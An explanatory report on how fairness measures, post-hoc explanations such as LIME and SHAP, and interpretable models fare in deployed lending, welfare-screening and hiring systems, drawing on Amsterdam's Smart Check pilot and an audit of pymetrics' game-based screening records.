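# Whether fairness, explainability and interpretability survive adversarial pressure in deployed AI

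## The three properties, their adversaries and the kinds of evidence

Banks, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit payment. Lawmakers, regulators and the public expect these systems to have three properties. Fairness concerns how the decisions affect different groups of people. Explainability means the organisation can give people an account of decisions about them. Interpretability means somebody can see how the system itself works. Computer scientists have produced methods for all three, but the basic versions assume that everyone involved wants them to work, which is often untrue. A lender may want to pass an audit without changing its model, a borrower wants the loan, and a fraudster may want to corrupt the system from outside.

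The deployer is the organisation that runs the system and is accountable for it. The decision subject is the person the system makes a decision about. Ruth, a hypothetical decision subject, applies online for a loan. She earns £30,000 a year, owes £9,000 and has been in her job for two years. The lender's model rejects her application.

### Fairness as a comparison of rates

Group fairness means that some rate is equal between groups of people, within a stated tolerance. The simplest version is demographic parity, which requires that groups receive the favourable decision at the same rate. Suppose the lender approves 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B, Ruth's group. Parity fails by 20 percentage points. The impact ratio expresses the same gap by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, which here gives 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6.

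Under the four-fifths rule, a convention from the hiring guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Ruth's lender, at 0.6, would have needed 40 approvals in group B to reach 0.8. Under EEOC (2024), a smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on a handful of people (3 of 10 against 5 of 10 also gives 0.6). *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes demographic parity as a stronger version of this rule, since parity requires a ratio of 1.

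The rule's official standing in the United States is weakening. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency plans to rescind the guidelines, projected to take effect in January 2027, while the statute behind them stays in force. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the rescission had gone to the White House for review by October 2026. In credit, Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) explains that a federal rule in effect since 21 July 2026 rejects liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for disparate impact, meaning neutral practices that fall harder on one group. Auditors can still compute the ratio, and some states and cities require bias audits of hiring tools.

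A better objection to the ratio than its legal status is that a low approval rate may simply reflect differences in creditworthiness between groups, as Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*. Equal error rates, called equalized odds, take those differences into account. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines equalized odds as requiring that, among people with the same true outcome, the decision not depend on the group. People who would repay must have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so must people who would default. Suppose that 80 of the 100 applicants in group A would repay, and 40 of the 100 in group B. A lender that approved exactly those applicants would satisfy equalized odds, even though group B's approval rate would be half of group A's.

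| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 40 |
| Approved among them | 48 (60%) | 24 (60%) |
| Applicants who would default | 20 | 60 |
| Approved among them | 2 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Approved in total | 50 | 30 |
| Share of approved loans repaid | 96% | 80% |

The error rates match exactly, but the impact ratio is still 0.6. A lender that approved everyone who would repay and nobody else would have an even lower ratio (40 against 80, or 0.5). The share of approved loans that borrowers repay, shown in the last row, also differs between the groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) summarises the theorems showing that demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration cannot all hold whenever the underlying rates differ between groups. Calibration means that a given risk score corresponds to the same actual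 risk in each group.

A fairness claim is incomplete until it names the rate being compared. A lender that can choose the measure after seeing the results could report the matching error rates and omit the ratio. Error rates are also hard to check from lending records, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Three accounts of one refusal

Suppose the lender decides with a points table. Everyone starts with 20 points, gains one for each £1,000 of income, loses one for each £1,000 of debt and gains two for each year in the present job. The lender approves applicants with 60 or more. Ruth scores 20 + 30 − 9 + 4 = 45.

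A table like this is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read directly. Rule lists and additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each input, can also be interpretable. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observe that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Online lenders mostly use other kinds of models, and Coots and colleagues report that these lenders' underwriting models often draw on thousands of variables. For such a model, the lender needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. Three kinds recur throughout the research, and Ruth's points table is convenient for trying them because the arithmetic is easy to check.

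*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain Ruth's loan score, the analyst generates many variants of her application with some entries altered and records the model's score for each. The analyst then fits a short linear formula to these scores, giving more weight to variants closer to the original and capping the number of terms. For Ruth, the formula would be close to the table itself: one point per £1,000 of income, minus one point per £1,000 of debt, and two points per year in the job. With a cap of two terms, it might keep income and job tenure and drop debt. For a complicated model, the formula describes only how the model scores applications similar to one applicant's, and a different applicant gets a different formula.

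LIME can expose real faults when nobody is trying to hide them. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist ones with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either. They also note that if a model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. LIME also bases each explanation on a random sample of variants of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

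SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the method of Lundberg and Lee, starts from the model's average prediction and divides up the distance to this applicant's. Say the average applicant earns £40,000, owes £6,000, has five years in the job and therefore scores 64. Ruth is 19 points below that. For a linear model whose inputs vary independently, each input's share is its weight times the difference between her value and the average:

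- income: 1 × (30 − 40) = −10
- debt: −1 × (9 − 6) = −3
- years in the job: 2 × (2 − 5) = −6

The shares add up to −19, so SHAP would attribute a little over half of Ruth's shortfall to income. LIME gave the slope of the score near her, while SHAP divides the gap between her score and the average into a share for each feature.

Complicated models need one more step because their inputs interact. Suppose a model deducts an extra 6 points from anyone with both an income under £35,000 and less than three years in the job. If an analyst changes the average applicant's entries to Ruth's one at a time, whichever of these two changes comes second appears to cause the whole penalty. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which assigns 3 points to each input. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of sharing meets three conditions together: the shares add up to the prediction, an absent input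 gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when its contribution grows. The exact calculation covers every subset of inputs (more than a billion for thirty inputs), so in practice analysts approximate it. A common approximation treats the inputs as independent, so it can run the model on combinations that no real applicant has.

A counterfactual explanation instead identifies a change to the applicant's circumstances that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person refused a loan at an income of £30,000 who would have received it at £45,000. The same rise in income would give Ruth the 15 more points she needs. The analyst searches for the smallest change to the inputs that produces the other outcome, holding everything else constant. Which change is smallest depends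 on how the analyst measures distance, and there are usually several candidates. Ruth would also reach 60 with an income of £39,000 and three more years in her job, or by clearing her debt and staying those three years. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering a varied set, partly because some circumstances are easier to change than others, but the deployer still chooses the set.

US credit law has a looser requirement, a statement of the "principal reasons" for refusal. Ruth's letter might list insufficient income and length of employment, both of which appear on the regulator's sample form, but she would not learn from it how much more she must earn. The lender must disclose its actual reasons, but as *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) notes, neither the statute nor the regulation defines well what makes a reason principal.

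None of these accounts settles the fairness question. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The model approves both, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. Approval rates alone would not reveal the difference.

### Two meanings of interpretability

The word "interpretability" covers two practices that have little in common. One is building a model that people can read, like Ruth's points table. This constrains the design from the start and limits how large the model can be. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can be expected to follow a linear model in which hundreds or thousands of inputs matter, even if every weight is visible.

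White-box interpretability studies a model's internal activations, without changing the model, to find out what it represents or is doing. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. Suppose the lender uses a large language model to summarise Ruth's bank statements. Nobody can read the model's billions of weights as a table, but a researcher with access to its activations could test whether they encode her ethnicity, which she never stated. The researcher might use a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect one thing.

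The difference affects who can check a model. Anyone who has the points table can recompute Ruth's score by hand. White-box tools require access to the network's internals, which a bank renting a model from a technology company usually lacks, and their measurements may be wrong. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals belong to neither practice, because an analyst can produce them from the model's answers alone.

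### Who gains from defeating them

The deployer under audit is the best-placed adversary because it knows the model, the data and often the audit method, and can change any of them. It wants a clean report at little cost, or wants to keep a profitable model that would fail the audit. It can select which records to hand over, choose a flattering explanation, or run one model for the auditor and another for the public. Fairwashing means making an unfair model appear fair through selected or manipulated explanations or audit evidence. How far the subject can rely on an explanation therefore depends partly on whether the deployer and the subject want the same thing from it (the cooperative case) or not (the adversarial case).

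Ruth, as a decision subject, wants the loan and sees much less: her refusal letter, whatever the lender publishes and the advice of other borrowers. She can alter only her own application. If she takes a better-paid job and can now afford the repayments, she has not deceived the lender. If she borrows money from a relative for the week in which the lender inspects her account, she raises her score without improving her ability to repay. The theory of strategic classification studies decision rules whose subjects change their behaviour, at some expense or effort, to get a better result. Such gaming threatens the three properties indirectly. A lender that sees applicants exploit its published rule has a reason to stop publishing it, and Wachter and colleagues list the fear of gaming among deployers' motives for secrecy. Where one group can game the rule more easily than another, their approval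 rates also diverge.

An outside attacker neither runs the system nor applies to it, and may want money, sabotage or an advantage for paying clients. This adversary typically sees only the public interface, but sometimes knows where the training data come from. Data poisoning means corrupting training data to change what a model learns. Prompt injection means planting text in a document so that a language model reading it does what the person who planted it wants. The roles can overlap, since a decision subject can use an attacker's method, for example when an applicant hides such text in her own bank statement.

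Most failures in deployed systems happen without any of these adversaries. Coots and colleagues examined 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3 to 8.8% for other racial and ethnic groups, and loans to women returned 9.1%, against 8.3% for men. The returns should have been about equal if the lender had priced risk accurately, so women were paying too much for their risk and Black borrowers too little. The researchers traced the gaps partly to miscalibration, with predicted risk too high for women and too low for Black borrowers. Nothing in the audit suggests that anyone caused this deliberately. Including race and gender in the model would correct the error, but fair lending law forbids it.

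Parties can have opposed interests without manipulating anything. The lender Upstart and the independent monitor of its lending model openly disagreed over a less discriminatory alternative, which Upstart said would reduce accuracy too much. Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* records that they reached an impasse and that the monitor did not validate the figures for Upstart's own proposed alternative. Showing manipulation requires evidence that somebody changed a model, an input or an explanation in order to defeat the check. Much of the field evidence shows only ordinary failure, but it is still relevant because a property that fails without an adversary is unlikely to survive one. The remedies differ, though, because an adversary responds to the auditor's measurements and an ordinary error does not.

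### What it takes to survive

No property holds against an adversary with unlimited money and access, so the useful test is economic. A property survives if breaking it undetected would cost more than the adversary will pay, and defending it costs no more than the deployer can afford.

Ruth can raise her account balance with money borrowed from a relative. If the lender looks at one day's balance, the trick is easy and works. If it asks for twelve months of statements, she must keep the borrowed money for a year, which few people can arrange. Sending an investigator to every applicant's employer would defeat the trick, but the lender cannot afford the visit on a £2,000 loan. Only the twelve months of statements pass the test. Detection counts as survival only if it comes early enough for somebody to act on it, since a finding of bias five years later does not get Ruth her loan.

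When the deployer is the adversary, auditors and regulators bear most of the burden of defence, and the second half of the test has to be judged by what an honest deployer under the same regime could bear. The verdict also applies only to the stated adversary. A defence that stops attackers who are unaware of it may fail against an adaptive attack, one tailored to that defence.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

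A mathematical proof covers every case within its assumptions, including adversaries nobody has thought of yet, so it is the only kind of evidence that can rule something out entirely, as the theorems on conflicting fairness measures do. But its assumptions may not match practice. Lundberg and Lee's theorem establishes that SHAP's division of credit is the only one that meets their three conditions, but not that Ruth will understand the result or that the lender ran the calculation on the model that refused her.

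Experiments show whether an attack or defence works on particular models and data, and how large the effect is. One successful attack is enough to prove that a property can fail, but experiments can't prove that a defence will withstand attacks the experimenters didn't try. They also don't measure how often anyone carries out such attacks on deployed systems.

Records and audits of deployed systems cover real decisions about real people, which experiments usually do not, but they are limited to what the deployer stored and agreed to share. Coots and colleagues had unusually good access, including every variable in the lender's model, but the lender withheld its risk score, so they trained a substitute on the same variables. They also had to use race and gender inferred from names and other data, because the law bars lenders from collecting them. Auditing is harder when the auditor suspects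 the deployer, because the deployer supplies the evidence.

Field studies can measure how much people change their behavior once a system judges them, and how much effort or money they spend doing so. Distinguishing gaming from honest improvement usually requires a second measure that the applicant cannot manipulate, such as whether the applicant repays a loan. Even with that measure, these studies undercount manipulation because the most successful cases go unnoticed.

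## What interviews and a city pilot show about putting the three properties into use

An organisation has to build fairness, explainability or interpretability into a model before anyone can attack that property. Most of the evidence on how organisations do this before a model goes live comes from interviews with their staff. Staff report what they remember and are willing to disclose, which may differ from what they did.

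### Fairness and explanations before 2020

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten large companies and surveyed 267 people across the industry. Most of the interviewees' teams had no fairness metrics. Many teams learned about problems from customers or the press. One software engineer said, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online." Of the roughly one-quarter of survey respondents who were asked about metrics and testing, 23% said it was very or extremely accurate that their team had fairness metrics, and 20% said the same of automated fairness tests.

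Missing demographic data was part of the problem. Comparing approval rates between groups requires knowing who belongs to which group, and many teams could collect this information only for a whole school or region, if at all. A team working on automated hiring built a tool to guess sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, but found it unreliable and decided not to use it.

These results probably make the industry look better than it is. Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had attracted bad press, and they suspect their interviewees cared more about fairness than most. Others declined because they feared leaks to the press or the loss of trade secrets.

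*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), the early reference point for explanations, reports interviews with about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations had used them. The explanations mostly went to the engineers who had built the model and wanted to find its faults. Domain experts such as loan officers were the next most common audience. One company produced SHAP-type explanations for lenders, whose risk analysts checked before launch that the model relied on the same inputs a person would. Customer support staff could use these explanations, but the company did not yet show them to end users directly.

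Some of the obstacles were technical. An insurance project wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but the calculation was too slow, and when the team ran it anyway, it kept returning the same few outliers. Organisations also worried that explanations could leak private training data, and struggled to generate counterfactuals that people could act on.

### What had changed by 2026

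Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, fairness testing usually depended on a keen individual or followed a public embarrassment. Studies from 2023 onwards describe in-house testing procedures, specialised jobs and formal requirements for explainability. One researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they thought AI ethics had become more important to the field. But practitioners still misread or distrust the output of interpretability tools. In finance, human resources and healthcare, firms often formally required fairness testing without assigning anyone with the expertise to do it.

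The trend is plausible, but it rests largely on what practitioners told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, while only three observed people at work and two ran controlled experiments. By 2025, practitioners also knew better than in 2019 which answers would sound responsible. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, 2025), based on 26 interviews across 23 countries, is less encouraging. It reports that practices were inconsistent and that teams often gave fairness a low priority. Geography may explain some of the difference, since only nine of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included participants from Asia.

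US lending is the clearest case of routine testing. Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026). Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending unit. The unit typically starts by rating how much risk a model poses to consumers. Reviewers then go through the model's inputs, which some firms sort into red (banned), yellow (needs more analysis) and green (clearly connected to creditworthiness). The riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, are also tested for disparate impact. Beyond this minimum, methods vary widely between firms.

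Black and colleagues attribute the minimum mainly to supervision. Financial regulators send examiners to inspect lenders whether or not anyone has complained, whereas the EEOC relies almost entirely on individual complaints. If they are right, lenders test because they expect to be examined. The interviews took place before the federal credit rule dropped disparate impact, so they describe a regime that has since lost part of its legal support.

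More people now read explanations, but most of these readers work at the firm or its regulator. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur asked twenty finance professionals, most of them in Europe, to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. The participants generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system must meet before anything else matters. One said that explainability was "for the regulator mostly". Another had shown SHAP plots to business colleagues who were used to regression coefficients. The colleagues could not make sense of the plots, so the participant had to translate them by hand into simpler categories such as "linear" and "inverse".

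Some firms now use a language model for this translation, turning SHAP values into prose. This step can also go wrong because fluent text may have little to do with what drove the decision. One participant in the study by Evite and colleagues insisted on constant manual checking for this reason. The study covered only people who work in or for financial firms, so it cannot show whether customers receive more than they did in 2019.

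### The cost of running explanations

The finance professionals disagreed about cost, largely because they worked at different scales. One whose organisation made little use of AI saw no major expense in running explanations. Another, at a larger operation, said managers closely watched the number of calls to the model. A third described counterfactuals as "a very expensive search if it's a big model".

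LIME and SHAP are expensive because they run many altered inputs through the model. According to *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026), the standard settings require 500 extra calls to explain one prediction with SHAP and 5,000 with LIME. Suppose Ruth's lender rents a model at a tenth of a penny per call and refuses 10,000 applicants a month. Making those decisions would cost £10. Explaining them would cost £5,000 with SHAP or £50,000 with LIME, which is 50p or £5 per person.

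A lender can afford either on a £2,000 loan, but a website that uses the same model to screen comments probably can't. The lender could also make fewer calls and accept a rougher explanation. Rawal and colleagues have a reason to stress the cost of the older methods, because they propose a rival that needs no extra calls. It fits one additive model to predictions the system has already made. The arithmetic does not depend on their proposal, however.

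Delay can be as much of a problem as cost. One participant told Evite and colleagues that nobody in customer service would use a tool that took an hour. Interpretable models avoid both problems because, like Ruth's points table, they produce an explanation along with the score. Amsterdam chose an interpretable model to screen welfare applications.

### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers already made that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. An investigation is a serious burden because officials can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the home. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

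The most detailed account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which explains the methodology behind a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Amsterdam's model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model. It used 15 inputs and sent any application scoring above 0.56 for investigation. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness* (a machine translation of the Dutch for "worth investigating"), groups the inputs under address, housing, previous benefits, assets and income. The inputs did not include gender or nationality.

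Being able to read the model helped the city consult its Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients. The city presented the model's inputs, and the council objected to year of birth, among others. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the developers then removed potentially discriminatory variables. The council nevertheless advised the city in March 2022 to stop the whole project. The register entry also lists staff training in using the model's output, but it contains nothing about explaining a flag to the applicant.

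The inputs did not reveal how the errors would fall, and the city needed outcomes to find that out. It ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

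| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse in the first three rows, but in the fourth row a flag on a Dutch applicant is more likely to be mistaken. The measures conflict because the table implies different base rates for the two groups, with about 60% of non-Dutch applicants in this data labelled as worth investigating, against 47% of Dutch applicants. Human investigators assigned those labels, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Amsterdam chose the second row as its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, but a city that wanted to defend its first model could have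 reported the fourth row instead.

### How reweighting moved the errors

To correct the bias, the city reweighted its training data so that some past cases counted more than others. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula. Each case's weight is the share of cases with the same group and outcome that would be expected if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual share in the data.

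Suppose there are 100 past investigations, 50 of Western applicants and 50 of non-Western applicants. Investigators found a problem in 20 of the Western cases and 30 of the non-Western ones. If group and outcome were unrelated, each group would have 25. A Western case with a problem therefore gets a weight of 25 / 20 = 1.25, and a non-Western case with a problem gets 25 / 30 = 0.83. For cases without a problem, the weights are the other way round. After weighting, problems appear equally common in both groups. Amsterdam's weights moved in the same directions.

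Reweighting worked as intended on the earlier applications, and Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. Full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that the model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women.

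Simulations by Ionescu and colleagues show why a narrower gap can mislead. They trained models with and without reweighting on artificial datasets that had accurate labels and two groups. Where a minority had the higher rate of a condition, reweighting made the models miss more of its cases, about 82 more per 10,000 members. Roughly three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness came from this harm to the minority, and the rest came from better results for the other group. Overall accuracy barely changed, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the harm.

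Missed cases in medicine leave patients without care, but in Amsterdam the harm falls on applicants who are flagged, since nobody investigates those who are missed. Reweighting tends to raise the number of flags in the group with the lower recorded rate, which in Amsterdam was the Dutch group.

### The live pilot

The city tested the reweighted model on incoming applications in 2023. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the register entry. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republication of the MIT Technology Review article. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The table shows which group had more wrongful flags at each stage.

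| | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch (30% more likely) | Men (14% more likely) |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | Almost equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women (22% more likely) |

By Lighthouse's analysis, the model also failed at its main task. It increased the number of investigations, and they were barely more likely to find a problem than before. One likely reason is the training data. More than half of the roughly 3,400 past investigations in it were labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will tend to score ordinary applicants too high. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold would have corrected the number of flags, but it has no equally simple explanation for the reversal between groups. Reweighting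 may have contributed, although the same weights had produced near-equality on the earlier applications.

The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of the model's performance are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so both sides would be comparing it with figures from an earlier period. The Pulitzer Center article, however, describes a human reviewing the same applications alongside the model.

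On bias, "inconclusive" may be a fair description. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated men and women identically, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 15% of the time. With three times as many wrongful flags in each group, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A few months of applications in one city are therefore weak evidence about the model, and even weaker evidence about how often careful projects end this way.

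Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city was uncertain whether the model discriminated. He later said it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that turned out to contain enormous bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, and he and others on the team wanted about another year of testing. The city then returned to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

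Amsterdam estimated that it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. That is about €330 for each application in the live pilot, although most of the money went on development. The city had hoped to save €2.4 million a year. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, doubts that such projects are an efficient use of money. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts says it is expensive to develop an algorithm properly, keep it running and involve the necessary experts, and suggests that preventing fraud in the first place might work better.

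The city wanted to know whether its model was biased, and none of the accounts describes applicants changing their details to lower their scores. Smart Check is therefore a baseline for deployment with a willing deployer and no known attacker. Under those conditions, the model stayed readable, but the city could not establish that it was fair.

The outside audit depended on the same goodwill. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to city staff, who ran them and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have fabricated the numbers, though it saw no sign of this. The city also failed to reproduce its own split of the data into training and test sets, and some of its new figures differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding would explain. An outsider who saw only totals would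 struggle to tell whether such a discrepancy was accidental or deliberate.

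## Records of deployed screening systems

The journalists who checked Amsterdam's model saw only totals that the city had calculated, but researchers studying pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers, obtained the individual scores. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. These records pass or fail the four-fifths rule depending on whether the analyst pools all the positions or tests each one separately.

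### How pymetrics screened applicants

Applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each job, the employer has at least 50 current employees play the same games. The screening company then trains a model to distinguish those employees' play from that of random people in its database, so applicants score well if they play like the staff. A score above 0.5 counts as "recommend" and a lower one as "do not recommend". The models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants on average. Bommasani and colleagues did not see the employers' final decisions, but they treat the remaining applicants as rejected because an average position drew 2,404 applications and recruiters could not review them all.

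*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a 2021 paper by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how pymetrics tried to remove bias from a model before deploying it. The models did not use race or gender. The company tested each model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their race and gender, with equal numbers from each demographic group. It searched for the combination of game features that predicted best with the least bias, and said it never deployed a model with an impact ratio below 0.8 on this test. If no model passed, staff could return to the employer to choose a different set of example employees.

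The bias group came from the general database of players, and the people who apply for a particular job may play differently. Suppose a model recommends 50% of the White players in the bias group and 45% of the Black players, a ratio of 0.9. If a vacancy at a bank attracts White applicants who play more like the bank's staff than the White players in the bias group did, the model might recommend 60% of them and still 45% of the Black applicants. The ratio for that job would be 0.75, even though the model passed its test on the bias group.

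Pymetrics supplied the records under an agreement that let it review a draft for 30 days and demand the removal of confidential information, but not veto findings. If the findings were negative, the company could start fixing the problem and have the publication mention its efforts. The researchers could not share the data and had to delete it within 24 hours of the agreement's end, so another team would need the company's consent to repeat the work. The researchers also could not independently confirm that the records were complete, although if Pymetrics had doctored them, it would probably have removed these results.

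### Pooled and position-by-position results

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. An earlier pooled analysis by pymetrics researchers also found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny.

The US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. A hypothetical example with two jobs, each with 100 Black and 100 White applicants, shows why this matters.

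| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Screening for both jobs fails on fairness, each against a different group, but the pooled figures for the two groups are equal. A Black applicant rejected for the finance job does not benefit when the warehouse favors other Black applicants.

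Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap that no single job has. Suppose a system recommends 80% of applicants from every group for one job and 40% for another. If Black applicants are more likely than others to apply for the second job, their pooled rate will be lower. The pooled ratio therefore partly reflects which jobs each group applied for.

Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Because hundreds of tests will produce some positive results by chance, they applied a standard correction that should keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged. They left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants of known race.

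| | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on this group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

Without the correction, 136 positions would show adverse impact on Black applicants. Chance is unlikely to explain the 82 that remain, because the same test flagged only six positions for Hispanic applicants, who were almost as numerous.

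The last column is higher than the one before it because the flagged positions drew about 490 applications each from Black applicants, compared with about 200 for the average position tested. Flagged positions tend to be larger partly because a gap of a given size is easier to confirm with more applicants. Some smaller positions may have equally large gaps that the test could not confirm.

If applications to the flagged positions from Black and Asian applicants had been recommended at the same rate as those from the most-recommended group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have been recommended. Applications and applicants are easy to confuse in these results. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to positions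 with adverse impact. In the paper, 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to those positions, and the share of Black applicants who applied to them is 30.7%.

In the invented example, the disparities in the two jobs cancel out. Hardly any real positions disadvantaged White applicants to the same degree, so the real figures probably pass mainly because fairer jobs dilute the disparities in others. Pooling the finance job above with a job of the same size that recommends half of each group gives totals of 90 of 200 and 110 of 200. This raises the ratio from 0.67 to 0.82, so the pooled figures pass even though the finance job alone does not.

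Less drastic pooling hid the problem almost as well. When Bommasani and colleagues pooled positions by occupation, the ratio for Black or Asian applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where the study had at most ten positions to test for either group.

### Limits of the pymetrics figures

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, so Bommasani and colleagues missed affected people and could not test many positions. They therefore expect their figures to understate the problem. This is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the ratios could be too high or too low if people who withheld their race scored differently from those who stated it.

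The records end in December 2022, four months after another company acquired pymetrics. The platform now belongs to Harver, according to *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026). The results may not hold for the platform's current models or for vendors that screen résumés instead of gameplay.

Adverse impact is also not a legal finding of discrimination. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, explain that US courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the ratio, and that an employer can defend a practice as necessary to its business. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they cannot say whether such a defence would succeed. Their data also do not show that anyone at pymetrics or its clients intended the disparities.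 Parties also dispute the comparison population in court, and some claims have failed because the claimants chose one that was too broad.

### The earlier audit that pymetrics passed

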